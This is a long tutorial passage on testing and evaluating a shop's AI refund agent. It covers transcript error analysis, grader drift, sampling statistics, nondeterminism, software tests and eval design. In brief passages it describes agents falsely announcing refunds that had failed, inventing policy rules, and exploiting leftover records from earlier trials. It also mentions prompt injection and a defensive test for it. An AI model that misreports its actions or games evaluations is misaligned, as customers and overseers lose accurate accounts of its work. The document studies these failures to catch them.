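The team first draws a random sample from all the agent's transcripts. For each transcript, the reviewer writes a sentence or two in plain words about the first thing that went wrong, without choosing from a list of categories. Researchers call this open coding.

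The first error matters most because it often causes the later ones. In one conversation, the order tool returns a price of 6400, in cents, and the agent reads it as dollars. The agent then passes the $64 refund to a member of staff, saying that the amount is above its limit. If a reviewer noted only "escalated a small refund", the engineers would take this for bad reasoning and try to fix the prompt, which did not cause the error.

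The reviewer then groups similar notes into failure types, a step called axial coding. Each type should be narrow enough to suggest a fix. "Policy errors" is too broad, since it would cover both an outdated document and a misread date. A language model can propose types for the reviewer to revise. Finally, the team counts the transcripts for each type and ranks the types by how often they occur and how much harm they do.

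A reviewer who notes only the first error in a transcript leaves later ones out of the table. If the agent reads an outdated policy and then miscounts the days, the reviewer records only the outdated policy. The team therefore has to read a fresh sample after it fixes the early errors. Husain and Shankar also let reviewers record every independent failure if they have time.

Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied transcripts. The reviewer reads at least 30 unaided, and then an AI agent searches the rest for likely instances of the same failures. The reviewer accepts or rejects each one, and stops when further reading neither reveals new failure types nor changes the existing ones. The search saves time but skews the failure counts, because a search for outdated policies will find more of them than a random sample would. A team that wants to rank failures by frequency should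 count them in a random sample and use the search only to collect extra examples.

### Before there are customers

A new agent has no transcripts, so the team has to make some. Anthropic recommends starting with the checks developers already run by hand before each release. The shop's engineers have been typing in the same dozen requests for weeks, and they can save those conversations and read them carefully. They can also invent requests, varying the product, the reason for the return, the delivery date and the customer's mood.

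Invented customers tend to be too easy to handle. They give their order number, ask for one thing and know roughly what the policy says, whereas a real customer may write only "it broke again". Some of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed found it hard to imagine what users would ask, and some teams tested only the "happy path", in which everything goes as planned.

The shop's old support emails are a better source because they contain real requests in customers' own words. Replaying them has its own bias, because those customers were writing to a person and can't answer the agent's questions. With either source, the team chooses the mix of cases. If a third of the invented requests involve late returns, late returns will cause many of the failures, however common they are among customers. Made-up requests can show that a type of failure exists, but not how common it is.

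### One hundred conversations from a pilot

After fixing the problems it found this way, the shop runs a two-week pilot in which the agent talks to customers and an employee approves every refund before it is paid. The agent handles 1,400 conversations, and the head of customer service reads 100 of them, chosen at random. (The pilot and its numbers are invented.) Nothing went wrong in 64 of the 100. The table sorts the other 36 by the first error in each.

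The shop gives each type a harm weight: 1 for an annoyance or a delay, 3 for a wrong decision or false information about money, and 10 for exposing private data.

| Failure type | Transcripts | Harm | Transcripts × harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval found last year's policy | 9 | 3 | 27 | Fix at once, software test |
| Agent counted thirty days from the order, not the delivery | 7 | 3 | 21 | Fix the wording, eval |
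| Policy was silent and the agent made up a rule | 4 | 3 | 12 | Eval |
| Agent read out another customer's address | 1 | 10 | 10 | Fix first, software test |
| Agent announced a refund that had failed | 3 | 3 | 9 | Eval |
| Order tool returned the price in cents | 5 | 1 | 5 | Fix at once, software test |
| Harness lost the order number, so the agent asked again | 4 | 1 | 4 | Fix at once, software test |
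| Reply was long and stiff | 3 | 1 | 3 | Leave for now |

Four of the types have causes in ordinary code or data, so the engineers can fix them and write software tests that don't need the model. These tests are faster and less noisy than an eval would be. The engineers delete the old policy and test that the search index holds only the current one. They convert the price to dollars and test the tool on an order with a known price. They make the harness keep the order number and test that it is still in the model's input after a long conversation.

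The shop repairs the address leak first, even though it happened only once. The order tool accepted any order number, so a customer who mistyped one digit could see a stranger's details. The tool now checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and a software test tries to open someone else's order. The weights are a matter of judgement. With a harm weight of 30 instead of 10, the leak would rank first instead of fourth. The calculation helps to order the middle of the list, but it shouldn't delay an easy repair to a serious fault.

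The price error also deserves more attention than its score suggests, because a reviewer should consider what an error could do as well as what it did. In all five transcripts, it only sent the case to staff. But a 90-cent sticker would come back as 90, and once the pilot's extra check ends, the agent could refund $90 without approval.

Three types of failure need an eval because they depend on what the model decides or writes. The policy set a limit of "within thirty days" but gave no start date. The engineers can correct that sentence in a minute, but they need tasks with deliveries 29, 30 and 31 days old to find out whether the agent now applies it correctly. Where the policy doesn't cover a case, the agent can make up a rule in countless ways, and no simple code check will recognise them all, so the grading needs a person or a judge model whose verdicts the team has compared with a person's.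 The false announcements also vary in wording, and a new instruction in the prompt may prevent only some of them, so the team has to measure how many remain.

The shop leaves the stiff replies alone for now. Even a seemingly harmless instruction to write less can have side effects: a line limiting the length of replies was one of the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code. The shop will try such an instruction once it has an eval that could reveal side effects.

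### Criteria drift

The reviewer, the head of customer service, changed standards during the reading. At first, the reviewer accepted any message saying that a refund was on its way. In the sixtieth transcript, the payment tool returned an error just before the agent confirmed the refund. The reviewer added a criterion that a confirmation must match the payment result, then reread the first 59 transcripts. Two of them had the same fault, which raised the number of such failures in the table from one to three.

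People need criteria to grade outputs, but they partly work out those criteria by grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them, to evaluate how GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks, and they graded some of the outputs as good or bad so that the tool could choose checks that agreed with their grades.

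Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Some also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke that rule, they wanted to require it only of most names. One participant gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

A new criterion may be a real requirement that nobody had thought to write down. But if a reviewer relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it, the rule may have been too strict, or the reviewer may have got used to bad work. If the head of customer service stops objecting to invented rules after the fourth one, the failure count will fall even though the agent has not improved.

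The study was small, and the participants worked briefly on a task that most of them had not chosen. Some of the drift may have come from people learning an unfamiliar task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, but they didn't test this. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Who's Keeping Score?*, a study of 12 practitioners who refined a model's scores for things like essays and résumés. This is only modest support, because the sessions were again short and three of the researchers had also worked on the first study.

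*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger test, which included experts working in their own fields. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people without such expertise wrote criteria, then saw a model's answers and wrote criteria again. Even the experts added criteria after seeing the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it.

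But many of the new criteria described features that the answers already had. When an answer began with its verdict on a breakfast cereal, a dietitian added a criterion requiring the verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the drift is discovery and how much is overfitting, with criteria fitted too closely to the particular answers on the screen. They advise experts to write criteria before seeing any output and revisit them afterwards. They haven't tested whether this produces more reliable grades.

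The two findings are compatible, and the shop can act on both. Before anyone reads the transcripts, the head of customer service writes down what the policy and the law require. Whoever changes a rule later logs the change and the reason for it, and the reviewer regrades earlier transcripts under the new rule. If the only reason for a change is that the agent keeps breaking the original rule, that rule should stand until somebody responsible for refunds agrees to drop it.

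A person's grades can also change while their priorities stay the same. In Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The average rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance, but individual scores varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points could be clearly distinguished from chance. The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. A refund is easier to judge than a research idea, so the head of customer service is probably more consistent. The shop can check by having the same person regrade twenty transcripts a month later without seeing the old grades.

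### When reviewers disagree

Husain and Shankar prefer to have a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", make the judgements. This keeps the grades consistent, but it can hide that another expert would grade differently. The shop therefore asks a second member of staff to grade the same 100 transcripts independently. This reviewer also finds 36 failures, but the two reviewers agree on only 80 of the 100.

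An agreement rate of 80% sounds better than it is, since two people who each marked 36 transcripts at random would often agree too. Both would mark a given transcript as a failure with probability 0.36², and both would pass it with probability 0.64², so they would agree about 54% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

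A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Experts can do worse than the shop's two reviewers. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, reports a kappa of 0.398 among four expert annotators on one label, for whether the agents had grounded what they told each other. (It uses Fleiss' version, which allows more than two reviewers.)

Reviewers can also give the same grade for different reasons. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes did this when scoring a chatbot's answers, and they relied on surface cues such as length and number of references. The shop's reviewers should compare their notes as well as their grades. If one thinks a goodwill refund on day 32 is fine and the other calls it a failure, the policy needs a clearer rule, and the confusion isn't the agent's fault.

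### What the sample can miss

Reading complaints finds failures faster than reading a random sample, since nearly every complaint contains one, but people complain about some failures far more than others. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses twenty customers and overpays another twenty. If half of the refused customers complain and one in a hundred of the overpaid ones do, the shop will receive about ten complaints about refusals and probably none about overpayments. The person whose address leaked may never find out. Anthropic notes that user feedback is self-selected, leans towards severe problems and seldom explains what failed.

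Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that patients and doctors choose to report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The shop can likewise use complaints to discover types of failure, but it should use the random sample to estimate how often each type occurs.

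Even a random sample will miss some failures. None of the 100 pilot transcripts showed the agent refunding the same order twice. If this happens in a share p of all sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no case in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* finds the highest rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, by setting that chance to 5%:

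(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100 this gives 2.95%. If double refunds were more common than that, fewer than 5% of samples of 100 would contain none.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. At the pilot's pace of 1,400 conversations every two weeks, a 3% rate would mean 42 double refunds in that time.

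The limit is higher for any small group of customers. If only eight of the 100 conversations were about gifts and all eight went well, the true failure rate on gifts could still be as high as 31% by the exact formula. The rates of failures that did appear are also uncertain. The address leak occurred once in 100 transcripts, but its true rate could be as high as 4.7% by the same kind of calculation.

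The formula also assumes that the reviewer would have recognised the failure. When a treatment is reported to have no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A second refund issued the next day in a separate conversation wouldn't appear in the first transcript, so the shop would have to search its payment records to find it.

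Reading more transcripts lowers the limit slowly. To bring it down to 0.1%, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 transcripts and find no double refunds. It takes much less work to make the harness reject a second refund on an order already refunded in full, and to test that it does.

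## Writing pass/fail tests for conditions that must hold

The shop's engineers now write software tests for the four faults the pilot exposed in ordinary code and data. Such a test normally depends on three assumptions: somebody knows the right answer, the same code gives the same result every time, and a failure means the code has a defect. All three hold for the price conversion test. An input of 6400 cents must always become $64.00, and if it doesn't, the engineers know which function to check.

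These assumptions can all fail when a test calls a model. A customer's complaint about headphones has many acceptable answers, so the engineers can't compare the reply with one correct text. The reply also changes between runs. When a run fails, the cause may be a defect, an unlucky reply or something in the environment, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that developers may be unable to tell which. Even a real defect may not come from a faulty line of code. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that the cause may lie in the model's billions of parameters, which the team can't edit.

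### Why the same request gets different replies

A model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how even the probabilities are. The software then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling.

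Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a simplified example of a support agent choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, it looks up the order 63.7% of the time, passes the case to a person 20.2% of the time, asks a question 14.2% of the time and denies the request 1.9% of the time. At 0.5, the chance of looking up the order rises to 86.9%. A different choice leads to a different tool call, which returns different data to the model, so one random choice can change the rest of the conversation.

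At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Engineers often use this setting to make tests repeatable, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) notes that the same prompt can still produce different text. The main reason is that a server batches several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

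Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect by sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

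A team that runs a model on its own machines can make that trade. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of medical agents, found that temperature zero gave the same text every time when the server handled one request at a time. With other traffic on the server, four of twelve test conditions produced more than one distinct reply in 20 attempts. The refund agent uses a model hosted by a vendor, so the shop can't control what other traffic the server handles.

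Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), one coding model solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. The zero setting never reduced the variation between runs. If the shop tests at zero and serves customers at 1, it is testing a different agent from the one its customers use.

Test results can also vary for reasons outside the model's calculations. The provider may update the model or send the request to a different version. The retrieval step may find a new document, or a tool may return new data. The date can also change the result. If a test order delivered on 1 March qualifies for a refund until the end of the month, the test will start failing in April even though nobody has changed the code. The engineers can prevent that by setting the clock inside the test and using a saved copy of the orders. They can't prevent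 changes on the provider's servers, so the most reliable approach is to leave the model out of the test.

### What engineers can still test exactly

The engineers can replace the model with a recorded reply, either saved from an earlier run or written by hand. The harness receives it just as it would a live one. This makes the test fast, free and repeatable, and lets the engineers try replies that the model might give only once in a thousand conversations.

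Some conditions are exact whether the reply is recorded or live. Chrome for Developers gives the example of an application that writes company mottos. Ordinary code can check that a motto has at most six words, but whether it suits the brand is a matter of judgement. The table lists exact conditions for the refund agent.

| What to check | Example | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Input built by the harness | The order number is still there after a long conversation | None needed |
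| Output format | A tool call names an existing tool and fills in every required field | Recorded or live |
| Tool arguments | The refund amount is a positive number | Recorded or live |
| Permissions | The harness opens only the logged-in customer's orders | Recorded |
| Final state of the database | There is exactly one refund, of $64, against order 5512 | Recorded or live |

If a test uses a live reply from the model, the check is still exact, but its result may change from run to run, so engineers should treat each run as one trial in an eval. A test that uses a recorded reply shows only how the harness handles that reply, not whether the model will produce it.

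### Three tests for the refund agent

In the pseudocode below, `recorded` stands for a list of replies that the harness receives in order. Each test starts with a fresh copy of the shop's data. The first test checks arguments, because a model may write an amount in words, make it negative or leave it out.

```
test "invalid amounts never reach the payment service":
    for amount in ["sixty-four", -64, 0, missing]:
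        shop = fresh_copy()
        shop.model = recorded([refund(order 5512, amount),
                               pass_to_staff(order 5512)])
        shop.run("My headphones have stopped working")
        assert shop.payment_calls == 0
```

The second checks that the $100 limit also covers split payments, such as two of $70 for the coffee machine.

```
test "refunds on one order share one limit":
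    shop = fresh_copy()
    shop.model = recorded([refund(order 7731, 70),
                           refund(order 7731, 70),
                           pass_to_staff(order 7731)])
    shop.run("My coffee machine arrived broken")
    assert shop.refunds(order 7731) == [70]
```

The third concerns double refunds, which the 100 pilot transcripts were too few to rule out. Suppose the payment service sends the money but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees an error and tries again.

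```
test "a retry after a lost confirmation doesn't pay twice":
    shop = fresh_copy()
    shop.payment_service = pays_but_loses_first_confirmation()
    shop.model = recorded([refund(order 6120, 40),
                           refund(order 6120, 40),
                           end_conversation()])
    shop.run("My kettle leaks")
    assert shop.payment_service.paid(order 6120) == [40]
```

This test uses a $40 kettle so that two refunds stay under the $100 limit. With two refunds of $64, the limit would block the second payment, and the test would pass even if the harness had no protection against duplicates. The last line also reads the payment service's records, since the shop's database may not show a payment whose confirmation never arrived.

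*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) deliberately introduces faults like this one, including timeouts, incomplete responses and changed data formats, while live agents do support and shopping tasks. It measures success by the final state of the database, as the shop does.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Software testers call the source of the correct answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "no" for 1900, a tester needs to know that 1900 was not a leap year to confirm the result. The tester can easily look that up, but nobody has a list of correct replies to every message a customer might send.

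Mughal and Bilal note that tests that use the system's current behavior as the right answer catch later changes but not existing bugs. If the shop had written its tests this way during the pilot, they would have required the agent to refuse refunds after fourteen days, as it would have under last year's policy.

One partial solution is to check a property, which is a condition that must hold for every input. For instance, any year that the function classifies as a leap year must be divisible by 4. This check doesn't need a list of answers, but it misses some errors. A function that wrongly classified 1900 as a leap year would pass, because 1900 is divisible by 4.

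For the refund agent, a useful property is that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. The engineers can check this without a model. A program generates thousands of random sequences of tool calls, with odd amounts, repeated requests and wrong order numbers, and feeds them to the harness. This method, called property-based testing, can find failing sequences that the engineers wouldn't have thought of. A single violation fails the test, because refunding more than the price is wrong regardless of how the request was worded or what the model happened to reply.

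Another option is metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998. The tester runs the system on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the system again and checks whether the two outputs relate as expected. Terragni's simplest example is squaring a number. Changing 7 to −7 should not change the result, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result is 49.

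In one such test for the shop, the engineers rewrite a customer's message in an angrier tone and check that the refund stays the same. In another, they make the delivery date a day earlier and check that no refusal becomes a refund, though some refunds may become refusals. Neither test requires anyone to label the correct decision, so the shop can run both on all its old support emails.

Metamorphic tests give false alarms, however. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 of them on three language models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2), using 36 relations, and found violations in 18% on average. The group checked 937 violations by hand, and only about 62% were real faults. The models are old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones, but the causes of false alarms remain. For example, a rewrite can accidentally change the meaning. If "it stopped working" becomes "I stopped using it",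 the customer's reason changes from a faulty product to a change of mind, and the shop may be right to decide differently.

Random variation also causes false alarms. If the agent grants a particular refund 90% of the time regardless of the customer's tone, two runs with different tones will still disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The engineers therefore have to run each version several times and compare the rates. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations, rerunning them whenever the prompt or model changes, and tracking the failure rate.

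### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code under the same conditions. Flaky tests are an old problem in software. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Google that flaky tests caused 3.5% of the company's continuous integration runs to fail. Any pass/fail test that calls a live model is likely to be flaky.

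A small amount of flakiness in each test adds up quickly. If the shop has 50 independent tests and each passes 98% of the time, the chance that all of them pass is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The suite therefore fails in nearly two runs out of three, even when nobody has broken anything. To get the whole suite to pass 99% of the time, each test would have to pass 99.98% of the time. (If the failures share a cause, such as an overloaded server, they tend to happen together, and the suite passes more often than this calculation suggests.)

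Engineers who see false alarms every day may set the system to rerun a failed test until it passes. With up to three attempts per test, the chance that a healthy system passes the whole suite rises from 36% to 99.96%. But reruns also hide real faults that, like false alarms, appear only some of the time. If a new prompt makes the agent refund the wrong item in 30% of conversations about orders with two items, a test for that fault fails only if all three attempts go wrong, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. Customers get only one attempt each, so 30% of those with such orders would get the wrong refund.

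It is better to fix the number of runs beforehand and count the passes. If the engineers run the test 20 times and require at least 18 passes, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time meets the requirement 99.3% of the time, while one that succeeds 70% of the time meets it only 3.5% of the time. With fifty such tests, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time on each would still fail at least one about 30% of the time, so the shop should keep most live-model checks in an eval with an overall score. Its pass/fail suite can then consist almost entirely of tests with recorded replies.

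When a live test fails, the engineers can replay its transcript by feeding the same model replies and tool results through the harness again. If the harness makes the same mistake, its code has a repeatable bug. If the harness handles everything correctly, the failure more likely came from the model's choice or the information it received.

Tests that never call a model can be flaky too, particularly if a model wrote them. Berndt and colleagues had GPT-4o and a Mistral model extend the test suites of four database systems. Of the 115 flaky tests they examined by hand, 72 relied on results arriving in an order the database doesn't guarantee. When the researchers planted a flaky check in the existing tests of one system, SAP HANA, the models copied it into two-thirds of the new tests. A team that uses a coding agent to write tests should fix its existing flaky tests first.

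### How thoroughly developers test their agents

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during its tests. It doesn't show whether the tests would fail if those lines contained a mistake. To measure that, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies that make at least one test fail.

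Suppose the shop's harness contains the condition `amount <= 100`, and the tool changes it to `amount < 100`. Tests with refunds of $64 and $140 both run that line but still pass on the faulty copy. Only the test with a refund of exactly $100 fails and so detects the fault.

In an October study, *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to ten popular open-source agent systems. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads tool calls or decides whether to retry. On average, the tests ran 44.27% of those lines and had a mutation score of 33.60%, so they missed about two-thirds of the planted faults.

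Individual systems varied widely around these averages. Kimi Code, a coding agent, had 92.83% coverage and a mutation score of 70.94%, while RD-Agent, which automates research and development, had 5.39% coverage and a mutation score of 3.58%. The number of tests explains little of this variation. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, had 2,352 tests to Kimi Code's 595 but reached 56.73% coverage, although it is also about five times as large. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's results partly to shared tools for building realistic fake replies, which let its developers test many situations without assembling each one from scratch.

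In a sample of 700 points where the code chooses between paths based on the model's output, tests never reached half. Tests covered every outcome for 50% of the checks on whether a policy allows an action, but for only 18% of the decisions about recovering from errors. The kettle test covers a decision of this less-tested kind, since the harness has to recover from a lost confirmation.

Low coverage doesn't prove that a system has bugs, and planted faults may differ from real ones. But Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that writes tests for this code, and it found 122 bugs in recent versions of the systems. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 when the study appeared. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of its actions, but it missed any secret stored in a list inside another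 list. The test put a fake secret in a nested list and searched the saved record for it.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They found conventional tests in 87.3% of the projects and tests of security or safety limits in 60.5%. Only eight projects, or 5.1%, had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks. In a prompt injection, text that the model reads, such as a web page or a customer's message, contains instructions meant to take control of the model.

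These percentages count the projects where reviewers found at least one such test, regardless of its quality. Companies may keep their security tests private, and the reviewers didn't measure how often they agreed with each other. Even so, the figure for prompt injection is low enough that the gap is probably real.

Dai and colleagues also found that nearly all the projects gave the agent several ways to perform the same powerful action, and that a safeguard on one didn't always cover the others. If the shop checks the $100 limit only in the chat harness, an agent that answers emails might pay refunds without the check. The engineers should put the check in the payment function that both agents use and test it through each agent. They can also test for prompt injection by recording a reply in which the model has obeyed a malicious message and checking that the harness still refuses to pay.

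### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

A program can pass all its tests and still be unacceptable to the people responsible for it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens with AI-written code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written each one, and either accepted the patch or requested changes.

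Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human work too, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark's tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

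Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards, which the benchmark's tests don't cover. Others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had also missed faults in how the code worked. OpenAI found tests with the opposite error, which reject correct patches for using a different function name.

The study's limits probably make the gap look larger than it would be in practice. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human programmer normally could. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the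 human patches.

The shop could run into the same problem if a coding agent writes its protection against double refunds. The agent might block every second refund on an order. That code would pass all three of the shop's tests, but a customer who returned a kettle one week and a toaster from the same order the next week would never get the money for the toaster. An engineer who reads the patch could spot the mistake and add a test for refunding two items from one order.

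## Building an eval from realistic tasks and reliable graders

The shop needs an eval to find out whether the agent still miscounts the thirty days, makes up rules or reports failed refunds as successful, because tests with recorded replies can't show this. The eval needs realistic tasks and graders that can tell good results from bad ones.

### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent usually have effects large enough to detect with a small set. The shop has 36 failed transcripts from the pilot and years of support emails. To turn a transcript into a task, an engineer saves the customer's request and the state of the order at the time, removes personal details, and writes down what the agent should have done.

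The agent may ask questions, so a second model plays the customer, as in τ²-Bench. The customer model's instructions must contain every fact the agent could reasonably ask for, such as the order number and what is wrong with the product. Otherwise it may make up an answer that could affect the result of the trial.

A model can also write extra tasks, but a person has to check them. In AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks*, a model wrote test messages for an imaginary healthcare chatbot, and some had the wrong label, such as a request for a repeat prescription marked as an emergency.

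If an eval contains only requests the agent should grant, an agent that grants everything will get a perfect score. Anthropic faced this problem with web search in its Claude chatbot. The model was supposed to search for things like the weather, but not for facts it already knew, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind of question could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. The team wrote tasks of both kinds, but still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the eval to get the balance right.

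In 24 of the shop's 40 tasks, the agent should grant a refund; in nine it should refuse, and in seven it should hand the request to a member of staff. (The split is invented.) An agent that refunded everything would pass 60% of the tasks, so the team reports results for each group as well as the total.

Tasks in which the agent should refuse are easy to grade badly. τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, includes airline requests that the policy forbids. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. To pass the shop's refusal tasks, an agent must therefore leave the database unchanged and send the customer a message giving the correct reason.

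Because the set contains a larger share of hard cases than the shop's real traffic, the agent's score will be lower than its success rate with customers. Suppose the agent passes 95% of the requests it should grant and 70% of the rest. If 60% of the requests in the eval are ones it should grant, it scores 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70%, or 85%. If 90% of real requests are ones it should grant, its success rate with customers would be 92.5%. To estimate that rate, the team has to weight each group's pass rate by the group's share of real conversations.

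### Making each task fair

According to Anthropic, two experts working separately on a good task would agree on whether an attempt passed, and both should be able to do the task themselves. Suppose a customer asks for a refund late on the thirtieth day after delivery and the conversation runs past midnight. One employee would grant the refund because the request came in time, and another would refuse because the deadline has now passed. The agent's result would depend on which of them wrote the task. The shop can fix the task by adding a sentence to the policy or choosing an earlier delivery date.

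The agent must also be able to find out everything the grader will check. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests looked for it in only one place. In some of METR's tasks, the instructions asked the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. The shop's grader can fairly require an order number in the closing message only if the prompt or the policy asks for one.

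Next, the team writes a reference solution for each task and runs it. This shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct result. The team should also run a few bad solutions, such as an empty reply or a refund of the wrong amount, because a grader that accepted everything would also pass the reference solution.

Such checks can reveal many faults. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of service tasks with emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions, reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, and found that 101 of them (17%) needed correcting.

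Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, however, a person using the agent's tools completed some tasks that every tested model had failed on every trial. Engineers should therefore read the transcripts and try the task themselves before deleting it.

Each trial starts from a fresh copy of the order database because a refund left over from the first trial would make a correct agent refuse a valid refund in the second. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude gained an advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. Trials that share equipment can also fail together. If ten trials fail because one server ran out of memory, the failures all come from a single server fault and are not evidence of a fault in the agent.

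### Choosing a grader

The table compares code, people and judge models, which are language models used as graders. Its figures for judge models come from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), in which five models from 2026 compared pairs of answers.

| | Code | Judge model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons, more for long transcripts | Several minutes of an expert's time per transcript |
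| Consistency | Same result every time | Same verdict on 91% to 98% of repeated prompts about varied user questions | The shop's two reviewers agreed on 80 of 100 transcripts (invented) |
| What it can assess | Database, tool calls, exact words and numbers | Meaning of a text, using only the material in its prompt | The whole case, including background that nobody wrote down |
| Refund agent | Was there exactly one refund, of $64? | Did the agent make up a rule? | Disputed cases, and labels for checking the judge |

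Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, using judge models where necessary, and using people sparingly to check the results. Code works badly when the meaning of a message matters. For example, a check that searched the agent's closing message for the word "refunded" would accept "your order can't be refunded".

A judge model needs the policy in its prompt to recognise a made-up rule, and the payment tool's result as well as the conversation to recognise a false announcement. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, with clear criteria and the option to answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The shop sends the unknown cases to a person, because counting them all as passes or all as failures would distort the score.

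Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps engineers see progress, but the customer still has no refund, so the shop records each part of a task separately and counts the trial as a success only if every part passes.

### Grading the outcome or the path

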